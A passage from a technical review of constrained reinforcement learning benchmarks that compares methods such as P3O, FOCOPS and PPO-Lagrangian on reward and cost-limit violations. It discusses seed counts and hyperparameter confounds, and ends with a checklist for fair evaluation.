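The share of safe tasks has the opposite weakness, because a robot that hardly moves counts as safe. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 23 of the 24 tasks but earned only 7.0 on the hardest level of Point Goal, where P3O earned 56.0 while staying within the limit. FOCOPS was safe on all three levels of Spider Lift but earned at most 0.4.

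The type of task also matters. Seven of P3O's eight wins came on tasks where a robot walks or runs forward. Five of FOCOPS's six came on navigation tasks, and the sixth on the robot arm.

Tomilin and colleagues also measured cumulative violation for four methods on the easiest level. P3O had the highest violation on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average excess over the cost limit of 25 was more than 25 during training, although its final cost was 19.3. P3O also learned fastest on average, so it got its early reward partly by breaking the limit. The PID multiplier produced less violation than the plain multiplier on every task where either broke the limit, as Stooke and colleagues intended.

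This seems to contradict the C-TRPO paper, where P3O had less total excess than C-TRPO on six of eight tasks. The penalty weight is a likely reason. In CRAX, P3O starts with a weight of 0.01 and multiplies it by 1.1 each time the policy breaks the limit. The weight takes 49 increases to reach 1 and 80 to reach 20, the fixed value in the original P3O experiments. Until then, the penalty is weak.

CRAX doesn't include CPO, PCPO, IPO or C-TRPO. It therefore can't settle how the second-order and barrier methods compare with P3O and FOCOPS.

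### Why the rankings disagree

FOCOPS has the second-lowest PointGoal reward in the CSPO table and exceeds the limit by nearly 6. On the similar Point Goal task in CRAX, it has the highest reward of the constrained methods at every level. The CRAX version has more hazards and runs 50 times as long, so the reward values aren't directly comparable, but the methods also rank differently.

**Seeds.** Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level and calculated how wide the 95% confidence interval would be with fewer. Half its width was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. With ten seeds it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks, where a run occasionally fails to learn anything.

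Using few seeds can also hide the problem. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Many comparisons in this field, including those for EPO, MDPO and ProSh, used three seeds.

**Settings unrelated to safety.** The CRAX results use a PPO clip range of 0.3, a default tuned for unconstrained running. The next table shows the results when Tomilin and colleagues changed only the clip range on the easiest level of Point Push, with three seeds and 300 million steps.

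| Method | Reward with clip range 0.3 | Reward with clip range 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS, which has no clipping | 50.3 | 50.3 |

FOCOPS is far ahead with the default clip range and last with the smaller one. The costs stayed within about 1 of the limit in all these runs. Raising the entropy coefficient, which rewards randomness, from 0.005 to 0.02 had a similar effect on the PPO-based methods. By contrast, the settings specific to each safety mechanism changed the reward of these four methods by a factor of 2.5 at most. Tuning a new method while leaving the baselines at their defaults can therefore produce a large gap unrelated to how the methods handle cost.

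**Tasks where the limit doesn't bind.** On the easiest levels of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, PPO met the limit without being trained to, at costs of 20.2 and 15.0. Differences in reward on such tasks don't measure how well a method handles constraints. PPO's two wins in the table are on Humanoid Height and the middle level of Walker Pathway, where its cost was 21.8.

**Chance differences between papers.** Three papers tested C-TRPO on PointGoal with the same cost limit, each using five seeds and 10 million steps. Its final cost was 29.6 in the C-TRPO paper, 23.3 in the C3PO paper and 24.8 in the CSPO paper, so it broke the limit in the first but not in the other two. The papers average costs over the end of training in different ways, which may explain part of the spread.

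### A checklist for a fair test

1. **Write down the limit, its units and a tolerance before the first run.** Use the undiscounted episode cost for reporting, and choose the tolerance from the standard error of the test.
2. **Train PPO without a limit on every task.** If its cost is under the limit, tighten the limit or leave the task out of the safety ranking.
3. **Add a policy that does nothing.** Its reward shows whether a "safe" method has learned the task at all.
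4. **Check each implementation on a small problem with a known answer.** The two-parameter example does this for CPO.
5. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** Include the shared settings, such as the clip range, entropy coefficient and learning rate, and pick the values on different seeds from those used for the final results.
6. **Use at least five seeds, and ten or more on hard tasks.** Plot the individual runs, since an average can hide one that failed.
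7. **Test the final policies on fresh episodes.** At a standard deviation of 30, a standard error of 1 takes 900 episodes per policy, while 128 episodes give 2.7.
8. **Record cumulative violation from the first step.** Report the number of epochs over the limit and the length of the longest violation with it.
9. **Report the share of episodes over the limit,** as well as the average cost.
10. **Show reward and cost side by side for every task.** If a single score is unavoidable, repeat the ranking with the threshold 1 higher and 1 lower, and say whether the order changes.
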